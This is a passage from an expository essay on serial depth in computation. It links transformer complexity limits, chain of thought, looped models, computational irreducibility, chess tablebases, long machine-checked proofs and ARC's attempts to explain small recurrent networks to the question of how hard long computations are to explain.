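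That conjecture depends on the choice of *N*. If *N* is prime and *r* is not a multiple of it, Fermat's little theorem gives a shortcut. The *n* squarings raise *r* to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, but only the remainder of 2<sup>*n*</sup> after division by *N* − 1 affects the result. For a thousand squarings and a prime below 1,000, finding that remainder takes about ten rounds, and raising *r* to it takes about ten more. Anyone who knows the two secret primes in the hard version can use a similar shortcut.

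Evaluating an arbitrary circuit is hard because a simple translation turns every problem in P into a circuit and an input. A constant-depth method for evaluating circuits would therefore place all of P in TC<sup>0</sup>. The obvious parallel method evaluates the circuit level by level, which takes one round per level.

All these separations are conditional because, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Conjectures about hardness can also turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several results that depended on it. The limits on transformers do not depend on that hypothesis, but theorists had trusted it, as they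 trust the conjectures behind those limits.

Recent proofs of lower bounds on circuit size have not settled the matter. In November 2026, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought separation for circuits that add and multiply numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved that checking a list of *n* items for duplicates takes more than a linear number of gates, with a lower bound of *n* times a power of log *n*. To place a problem outside TC<sup>0</sup>, a proof would have to show that no polynomial number of gates is enough at any constant depth.

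### Adding depth by writing

A chain of thought gets around the limit by adding forward passes. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is, if the transformer first writes about *T* tokens. This holds for any *T* that grows polynomially with the length of the input.

In this construction, the model writes the output of one gate per token. Its position encoding, a list of numbers that marks each token's place in the text, stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches those values from the text, and an MLP layer computes the gate's output. For example, a circuit might output 1 when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1. Given those inputs, the model first writes 1, the output of a NOT gate applied to *x*<sub>1</sub>. It then reads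 that token and *x*<sub>2</sub> and writes 1, the output of an AND gate.

Because the position encoding contains the circuit's wiring, this construction needs a different network for each input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe a related theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that avoids this. It shows that transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P when they write polynomially many tokens. The model simulates a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, and the model finds the symbol at the current place on the tape by attending to the last step at which the machine was there.

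A very short chain of thought adds no computational power in this theory. If each token has two possible values, there are 2<sup>*T*</sup> possible texts of *T* tokens. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This takes only *n* copies of the network when *T* is log<sub>2</sub> *n*, so the whole computation stays in TC<sup>0</sup>, but it takes 2<sup>1000</sup> copies when *T* is a thousand.

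Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers of various depths. Some learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write intermediate results first. A third group, the "hint" models, had to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back. These models received the same extra information during training as the second group but gained no serial steps, so they help separate the chain of thought's two possible benefits, extra training information and extra serial computation.

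The experimental results match the theory well. Only the models with a chain of thought did well on permutations of five items. The others mostly scored about 20%, the expected score from guessing one item in five. Chain of thought helped most on circuit evaluation when models had few layers. Shallow hint models could also handle lists of moderate length when adding numbers modulo 7, a task in TC<sup>0</sup>.

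The results on iterated squaring are harder to interpret. Even a one-layer model could do the task perfectly with a chain of thought, while models without a chain of thought struggled. But the divisor was always a prime below 1,000, so Fermat's shortcut was available. Training did not find a shallow method, but that does not prove that none exists.

The content of the text also matters. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning steps and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it more forward passes, but no intermediate results to carry from one to the next.

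### Adding depth by looping

Looping a block of layers adds serial steps without adding text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can compose a list of *n* permutations of a fixed set if it loops the block a number of times proportional to log *n*. Such looping also lets it decide whether two points in a graph are connected. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do either task for inputs of every length.

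Combining permutations in pairs makes the first result plausible. Each pass through the loop can halve the length of the list, so a list twice as long needs only one more pass. Evaluating a deep circuit, however, may take far more than a logarithmic number of passes.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, proved that looping can also replace written steps. In their construction, each pass through the looped block carries out one step of a simulated machine, and the model writes a token only after *L* passes. Compared with the same simulation without looping, it writes 1/*L* as many tokens and needs a context window 1/*L* as long. With 100 loops, a simulation of a million steps needs 10,000 tokens. The number of serial steps is unchanged, but 99 of every 100 intermediate states no longer appear in the text.

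The number of loops has a limit, which rises with the memory the simulated machine uses. Zhou and Lu also assume the model starts with a suitable set of stored activations, and they do not count the computation needed to produce them. They ran no experiments. They suggest such computations could be hard to learn because ordinary training would not correct the hidden steps directly.

### Trading size for depth

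All these limits on shallow circuits apply only to circuits of limited size, because a large enough lookup table can replace any computation. For a function of *n* bits with a yes-or-no answer, the table is a circuit with one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes. NOT gates flip the bits that should be 0, so each AND gate outputs 1 only for its own input. A final OR gate combines the results. The depth is three for any function, but the circuit may need nearly 2<sup>*n*</sup> gates. For 10 bits that is about a thousand, and for 300 bits it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

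Larger lookup tables let a network compose a list of permutations in fewer rounds. Five items have 120 permutations, so a table for composing any two of them has 120<sup>2</sup>, or 14,400, entries. With copies of this table, a network can compose a list of a thousand permutations in ten rounds. A table for composing ten permutations at a time reduces this to three rounds but has 120<sup>10</sup> entries, or about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Composing all thousand in one lookup would take a table with more than 10<sup>2000</sup> entries.

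Clever circuits can be smaller than plain tables, as Fermat's shortcut and the light switch show. For a task with no such method, removing serial steps requires a much larger network. Depth is therefore a separate limit from size only for networks too small to hold the tables. If a small network correctly composes long lists of permutations, a researcher can rule out a complete table and then look for the intermediate results. But if the lists are short or the network makes mistakes, memorisation remains a possible explanation.

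### From the theorems to trained models

The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a maximum context length. For any maximum, some finite network of constant depth answers every input correctly, and that network need not be enormous. A transformer with 60 layers has far more depth than pointer doubling needs for a chain of a million steps. Membership in TC<sup>0</sup> therefore does not determine how long a chain a particular model can follow in one pass. Estimating that requires counting the serial steps in the actual network.

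The theorems also concern worst cases. A method counts as a solution only if it works for every possible list of swaps. But a story about five balls may mention only a few swaps, or may keep swapping the same two balls. When only two balls are ever swapped, the light-switch method is enough, and a shallow model could answer correctly without being able to solve the general problem.

A network also does not necessarily learn everything it can express. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved for one simplified case that a one-layer transformer can learn to track a changing state with a chain of thought when trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights. Their result covers permutation tasks as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>.

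How well the model then handled longer problems depended on the structure of the task. In tasks like addition modulo 6, exactly one action leads from a given state to another, and a model trained on short problems could solve much longer ones. Among permutations of five items, 24 send any given item to any given place. Huang and colleagues found that this ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant entries, so it could solve problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Repeatedly training the model on its own longer solutions overcame this limit, doubling the length it could handle at each stage.

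None of these results measures how hard a computation is for people to understand, and even a circuit of depth three may contain millions of gates with no pattern.

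## What it would mean to explain a long computation

A person who asks how a computation works may want to know what operation it repeats, what happened in one run, how to predict the result, or why the method works. Extra steps make some of these questions much harder to answer and hardly affect others. The table gives the answer to each question for a walk of a thousand steps around the eight-item cycle.

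| Kind of explanation | Question | Answer for the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Step rule | What does the computation do at each step? | Look up the current item |
| Trace | What happened in this run? | From item 1: 4, 6, 2, 7, 3, 8, 5, 1, 4 and so on, for a thousand items |
| Prediction | What is the result, without running the steps? | The starting item, because 1,000 is a multiple of 8 |
| General reason | Why does the method work for every start and every number of steps? | Each lookup moves one place along the cycle, so *k* lookups move *k* places |

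When every step of a computation applies the same rule, extra steps add almost nothing to its description, because only the number of repetitions changes. But a computation that does something different at each of a million steps needs a million instructions, so its description grows with its depth.

The trace grows in proportion to the number of steps. A person who does one lookup a second needs about 17 minutes for a thousand steps, 12 days for a million and 32 years for a billion. The individual steps don't get harder to follow, and once someone has written the trace down, several people can check different parts of it at the same time.

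Prediction needs a shortcut, and the cycle has one because it repeats every eight steps. No single entry in the lookup table shows this length, so someone has to go around the cycle once to find it. After that, dividing the number of steps by eight replaces any number of lookups, because the remainder gives the position in the cycle.

The general reason rests on an invariant, a property that holds before and after every step. Here the invariant is that after *k* lookups the walk is *k* places along the cycle from its start. This is true when *k* is zero, and each lookup moves the walk one more place, so it is true for a walk of any length. The argument is the same length for five steps as for a million. Without a known invariant, people can confirm that a procedure works only by running it on one input after another, and each extra step makes every run longer.

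Someone who knows the step rule can always predict the result by running it. Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding to prediction and other practical goals, so whether the step rule meets their standard depends on how long a prediction is allowed to take.

### Repeated squaring

The shortcut for the cycle is easy to find, but the shortcut for repeated, or iterated, squaring can be much harder to find. If we start from 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, we get 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

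The shortcut resembles the one for a prime divisor, but it uses the fact that 77 is 7 times 11. Multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 60, and by Euler's theorem, the 60th power of any number that shares no factor with 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Every 60 in this exponent multiplies the result by 1, so 1,024 can be replaced by its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. This gives 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, the same answer as before.

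With 77, writing out the trace also shows that it repeats every four steps. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, a run would almost certainly not repeat within any practical time. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) used such a run to lock a message for a chosen period. The sender picks two large secret primes *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and encrypts the message with an ordinary key. The sender then takes a starting number *a*, squares it modulo *n* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and adds the result to the key to disguise it. The recipient receives *n*, *a*, *t*, the disguised key and the encrypted message, but not the primes.

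Suppose the recipient's computer does a million squarings a second and the message should stay locked for a year. The recipient must then do about 32 trillion squarings, one after another. The sender can first reduce 2<sup>*t*</sup> modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), so for a 2,048-bit *n* the whole calculation takes only a few thousand multiplications.

Rivest and colleagues note that computing (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) from *n* is provably as hard as factoring *n*. The lock also relies on the conjecture that extra processors hardly speed up the squarings. They rejected a simpler design, in which the recipient finds the key by trial and error, because a thousand computers could search a thousand times as fast.

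A faster computer does help. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the people who had just solved LCS35, a puzzle of this kind from the 1990s that its designers had expected to take about 35 years. The first solver, Bernard Fabrot, finished in about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor, but he still had to do all of the roughly 80 trillion squarings.

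In these puzzles, the sender and the recipient both know the step rule and the invariant that after *k* squarings the current number is *a* raised to the power 2<sup>*k*</sup>, modulo *n*. The invariant explains why the procedure yields the right key, but the recipient cannot get the key from it directly. Only the sender can predict the result, because the sender knows one prime of about a thousand bits. A small fact that appears nowhere in the trace can thus remove trillions of steps. When a network seems to need many dependent steps, researchers' failure to find a shortcut is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

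### Wolfram's argument for irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, argues that most complicated processes have no shortcut for anyone to find. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, called such processes computationally irreducible. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, defines the term to mean that nobody can predict the system's behaviour except by going through almost as many steps as the system itself. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

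1. A system that follows fixed rules carries out a computation, and so does anyone who predicts it.
2. A general method of prediction has to outrun the system, which means reaching the result in fewer steps.
3. A universal system can imitate any other system, including a predictor. A predictor that could always outrun it would have to outrun itself, so there is no such predictor.
4. Almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of a universal system. Wolfram calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence.
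5. Almost every such system is therefore irreducible.

The argument about imitation has a gap, because imitation takes time. If a universal system needs a thousand steps to imitate one step of a predictor, the predictor could be a hundred times faster than the universal system without having to be faster than itself.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a rigorous limit on how much a universal Turing machine can be sped up. A Turing machine can provably compute some functions in time *n*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *n* but not in time *n*<sup>2</sup>. A universal machine can imitate all the machines that compute these functions with only a logarithmic slowdown, so a large enough speedup of the universal machine would compute them faster than the proof allows. The possible gain is therefore at most a factor of about log<sup>2</sup> *n*. This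 theorem depends on no unproved conjecture, but it concerns machines that do one operation at a time, so many processors might still shorten the chain of dependent steps.

Zwirn and Delahaye also found the usual definition of irreducibility too strict. An algorithm could go through states slightly different from the system's own and correct the difference at the end. It would save no time, but under a literal reading the system would be reducible, because the algorithm never passes through the system's states. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) likewise calls for a definition that allows steps "not too different" from the real ones. Irreducibility is also a property of a family of runs, not a single run, because the fastest program for any one result just prints it. Similarly, the limits on shallow circuits apply only when a lookup table would be too large.

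The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture. Wolfram supports it by pointing out that scientists can study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts, many of which use invariant quantities. But a process can look complicated and still have a shortcut.

Rule 90 is an example. Like Rule 110, it has a table of eight entries, and a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on. From a random starting row it produces rows that look like noise. After two steps, however, each cell depends only on the starting states of the two cells two places away, because its own starting state enters the sum twice and cancels out. After four steps it depends only on the two cells four places away, and the same holds for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven rounds of parallel work can replace a million steps.

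### How hard Rule 110 is to predict

Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, contrasts linear rules of this kind with Rule 110, for which nobody knows such a shortcut. The contrast uses NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log *n*. Theorists have shown that predicting various linear rules is in NC. At the other extreme are P-complete problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, each of which can encode every other problem in P. If any of them were in NC, all of P would be, which most theorists believe is false.

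*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proved that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. A later survey, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011), describes Rule 110 as the simplest cellular automaton with such a proof. It has two states per cell, while earlier proofs for automata with a single row of cells needed at least four.

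Mathematicians already knew that Rule 110 was universal, but that did not settle how hard it was to predict. The original proof used a simple machine as an intermediate step. That machine stored its data as very long rows of marks, so Rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to simulate an ordinary computation. A parallel shortcut for Rule 110 might have saved only the time wasted by this simulation.

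Neary and Woods removed that stage by using a cyclic tag system to simulate a Turing machine. A cyclic tag system has a string of bits and a list of words. At each step it deletes the first bit of the string, appends the current word if that bit was a 1, and moves to the next word in the list, returning to the first after the last. With the words 001, 01 and 11, the string 011 becomes 11, then 101, then 0111. Rule 110 can simulate such a system, and the whole chain of simulations slows the original computation only polynomially. A very fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would therefore speed up every computation in P.

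Even if P and NC differ, the theorem rules out only very large speed-ups. A cell's state ten steps ahead depends on 21 cells, so a table of 2<sup>21</sup> entries, about two million, gives it in one lookup. With copies of this table, a network can run a million steps in 100,000 rounds. Jumping a hundred steps at a time would need a table of 2<sup>201</sup> entries, but P-completeness does not rule out a better method that needs only a thousand rounds. The theorem therefore does not fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Rule 110 has no shortcuts.

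The difficulty also depends on the starting row. The universality proof needs a fixed pattern that repeats forever on each side of the input. Neary notes that if all the surrounding cells are off instead, an algorithm can decide whether one row ever leads to another. A network that predicts Rule 110 well on typical short rows might be relying on regularities that don't hold in the rows used in the proof.

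### Predicting only part of the result

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if small-scale rules and conditions determine it but people can derive it only by simulation. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A pattern of five live cells called the R-pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and people know this number because they ran the pattern. Every change follows from the step rule, and people can produce the trace, but they have no shorter way to predict the outcome.

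But physicists rarely need every detail of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that predict only the coarse features of a cellular automaton. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with a single label, discarding its other details. They then looked for a rule for updating the labels. Labelling the blocks and applying this new rule once had to give the same row of labels as running the original rule for *N* steps and then labelling the blocks.

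Israeli and Goldenfeld's clearest success was with Rule 146, which produces rows that look random. They divided each row into blocks of three cells and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were on. Checked every three steps, the labels follow Rule 128, under which a block is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous check. A solid stretch of 1s therefore loses one block at each end every three steps, so a stretch of 21 blocks disappears after 33 steps, whatever the cells around it do. Someone who only wants to know how long solid stretches last can ignore the apparent noise.

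Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules of this size. A coarse version can be as complicated as the original, so having one does not guarantee that a rule is predictable. For the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, they found none and could not say whether a larger search would have succeeded.

They also coarse-grained Rule 110, but learned very little from it. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if a block of five cells has the label 1 only when it contains that sequence, every label is 0 after the first step. This prediction is correct for any number of steps but has almost no content. Their less trivial coarse versions kept most of the detail. With blocks of 11 cells, for example, they could remove only 463 of the 2,048 possible block states.

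An irreducible process can have predictable features, but they may not be the ones anybody cares about. Similarly, a researcher might be able to estimate how often a neural network answers correctly without being able to predict any particular answer, but a user who relies on one answer needs that prediction.

### Chess endgames

In chess endgames, people know the rules exactly and can verify that the play is perfect, yet often cannot say why it works. A tablebase is a database that records, for every position with a small number of pieces, whether the side to move wins, loses or draws. Programs build it backwards from the end of the game:

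1. Mark as lost every position in which the side to move is in checkmate.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new marks appear. The remaining positions are draws.

The program also records the round in which each mark appears, which shows how far each position is from checkmate. The complete tablebases for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions and include forced wins of over 500 moves. After playing through wins of more than 200 moves from earlier databases, the chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner does.

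Predicting the result of a position takes one lookup, but only because someone has already run more than a thousand rounds of computation, each depending on the last, and stored the results. The tablebase also supplies an invariant that proves the play wins. Whatever the defender does, the winning side has a move that brings checkmate closer. But the distances to checkmate come from the tablebase, so stating the invariant in full takes as much space as the tablebase.

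The win with a king and rook against a lone king, which takes at most 16 moves, has a much shorter explanation. The rook confines the defending king to a rectangle, and the attacker keeps shrinking the rectangle until the king has nowhere to go. Nobody has found a comparable idea for the wins of over 500 moves. People can therefore have an invariant and still lack a reason they can use, because the invariant also has to be short.

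The rules of chess and the procedure above are enough to rebuild the seven-piece tablebase, so it has a short description and its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Its logical depth is high unless some other short program can produce it much faster. But to a player who cannot run the procedure, the tablebase is hardly different from a list of trillions of unrelated facts.

It is hard to tell how much of this difficulty comes from the number of moves, because the longest wins occur in endings with the most pieces, which also have far more positions. Explanations can also come well after the result. In 1983, Ken Thompson's database showed that two bishops can beat a knight in at most 66 moves, although theorists had long thought the knight's side could draw. The grandmaster John Nunn later used such databases to write practical guides to endings of this kind, turning some of the stored results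 into advice people could follow.

### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have a similar problem with very long proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and verify every step. Mathematicians who accepted it were trusting the computer, so in his view they had introduced a kind of experiment into mathematics. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is only a way for people to check a proof and doesn't affect whether it is one.

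The dispute has returned with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, observes that these checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

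De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Their disagreement with those who accept the Lean code as a proof is partly about what kind of explanation a proof must provide. The code is a complete trace of valid steps, but it lacks a general reason in a form people can grasp.

These proofs are poor evidence about serial depth, however, because a proof can be too long to survey without containing a very long chain of dependent steps. Appel and Haken's configurations did not depend on one another, so a thousand computers could have checked them at the same time. A computer can also check many parts of a Lean proof in parallel, because checking one theorem requires only the statements of the earlier theorems it uses, not their proofs.

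The first proof someone finds may also be much longer than necessary, so its length is only an upper limit on the length of an explanation. Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, gave the real length as 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants the field to put more effort into giving each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

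## Why explanations may degrade as steps accumulate

A proof in Lean stays valid however long it is, because every step is exactly right. Explanations of trained networks are usually only approximately right, so extra steps could make them worse as well as longer. Four arguments support this: the cases to check may multiply with each step, small errors may compound, the same weights may serve different functions at different steps, and some questions about deeper networks are provably harder to answer.

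### Counting the cases

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is "on" when its result is positive and "off" when ReLU sets it to zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, which is easy to analyse. But each pattern has its own weighted sum, and different inputs can produce different patterns.

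According to the argument from cases, an explanation has to cover every pattern that can occur, and each further step can split every existing pattern into several new ones. The number of cases can therefore grow exponentially with depth. Two neurons running for two steps allow 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, patterns, and sixteen neurons running for ten steps allow 2<sup>160</sup>, or about 10<sup>48</sup>. These are upper limits, since many patterns never occur.

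The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict a model's behaviour from its weights, encountered this problem in very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 3, 8, 5, the correct answer is the third position.

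These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step:

*h*<sub>0</sub> = 0

*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = ReLU(*W*<sub>hh</sub>*h*<sub>*t*</sub> + *W*<sub>hi</sub>*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

logits = *W*<sub>oh</sub>*h*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the next number in the sequence, and the hidden state *h*<sub>*t*</sub> contains the activations of the *d* neurons. The matrix *W*<sub>hi</sub> feeds in the new number, *W*<sub>hh</sub> carries the old state forward, and *W*<sub>oh</sub> turns the final state into a score for each of the *n* positions. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The three matrices have *d* + *d*<sup>2</sup> + *nd* parameters.

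### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

To ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is a figure deduced from the network's weights and structure rather than from running it on examples and counting its successes. The estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before anyone has looked at the weights.

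In *Competing with sampling*, ARC accepts that the explanation behind a good estimate could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because ARC wants an algorithm to use the explanation. An ARC-style explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of understanding a person could hold in mind.

One of the two ways ARC judges an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because ten thousand random sequences typically measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 percentage points, whatever happens inside the network. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

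The other way is surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. If a researcher checks whether a weight is positive and either result was equally likely, the check adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2<sup>11</sup> adds 11 bits. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the actual accuracy also adds to the total.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. Training can account for that many coincidences, so an explanation that needs more has probably counted several consequences of one cause as separate coincidences. The optimisation cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights, so an explanation with a higher total than that certainly fails.

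### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC studied three networks of increasing size:

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Over 99.99% | All of it |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less all of it |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | The approximate roles of five neurons |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a perfect hand-built version of the smallest network. At each step, its first neuron takes the new number, subtracts its own old value and adds the other neuron's. The second neuron computes the negative of this result, and ReLU then replaces any negative value in either neuron with zero. If the inputs are 3 and then 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 0 and 2 after the second. A positive final value in the second neuron means the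 second number is smaller.

The trained network follows this design only roughly. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form *a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, where both coefficients are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, so the network makes mistakes only when *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

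The surprise came to about 40 bits. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them accounted for 14 bits, the comparisons of coefficients in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

The network with 32 parameters already had too many regions for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation. But it had approximate symmetries, so one calculation could replace several. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. The estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it learned enough to build one by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

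For the network with 432 parameters, checking regions was hopeless, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their two old values. Neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the sequence 2, 5, 3 they behave as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
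|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the previous number when finding the largest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used the idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten such maxima and is 99% accurate.

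ARC could not extend this analysis to the whole trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. Without a way to handle these errors, ARC had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that matches sampling and says that success would be a major breakthrough.

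Some readers published partial accounts in response to the challenge. One closely fitted the activations of four neurons using only the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. Another found that the network seems to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two numbers comes first. These accounts describe more of the network, but none provides an estimate that matches sampling.

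Neurons 2 and 4 also raise an objection to the argument from cases. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but ARC avoided checking each one by proving by induction that the two neurons hold the right values after every step. This invariant covers every order and every sequence length. Cases multiply for someone who checks regions one by one, but another kind of explanation might avoid this if the remaining neurons have invariants too.

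### Separating depth from size

The three networks cannot show whether depth made explanation harder, because the number of neurons grew along with the length of the sequence. From the second network to the third, the steps rose from 3 to 10 and the parameters from 32 to 432. The larger network might have been just as hard to explain if it had read only three numbers.

The task also has a shallow solution. A circuit can compare every pair of numbers at once and pick the one with exactly one larger number, which takes the same number of rounds for a sequence of any length. The ten dependent steps come from the design of the recurrent network, which has to read the numbers in order.

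A better comparison would have the network output the second-largest number itself instead of its position. With 16 hidden neurons, the network would then have 288 parameters at any sequence length. The memory needed would also stay constant, because a good method only has to remember the two largest numbers so far. Researchers could train such networks on sequences of 3, 10, 30 and 100 numbers, choose networks with similar accuracy, and measure how much computation a mechanistic estimate needs to match sampling. A second series of experiments would fix the length at ten and vary the number of neurons.

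Sampling also gets slower on longer sequences, so the useful measure is the ratio of the compute the two methods need. If that ratio rose steeply with sequence length while the parameter count stayed at 288, the extra steps would be responsible. If it rose only with the number of neurons, AlgZoo would be hard mostly because of the models' size.

### How errors add up

ARC's trouble with approximations illustrates a more general argument that small errors may accumulate over many steps. This argument applies when the explanation of each step is slightly wrong, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and later steps don't correct earlier mistakes. If an explanation is right 99% of the time at each step, and its mistakes are independent, it is right on all of ten steps about 90% of the time, and on all of a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

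The third assumption is the weak one, because a network may shrink old errors as it runs. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and also multiplies the error it inherits by some factor. The total then depends far more on that factor than on the number of steps:

| What each step does to earlier error | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by a tenth | 0.07 | 0.10 |
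| Leaves it unchanged | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Enlarges it by a tenth | 0.16 | 1,378 |

If each step adds an error of 0.01 but shrinks the earlier error by a tenth, the total never exceeds 0.1, because at that level each step removes as much error as it adds. Errors can matter even less in a computation that keeps returning to a few well-separated states, where a slightly wrong description of one step does no lasting damage. This may happen in looped models whose activations settle into stable cycles. Under a chaotic rule, however, a tiny mistake grows and soon ruins the prediction of any particular run.

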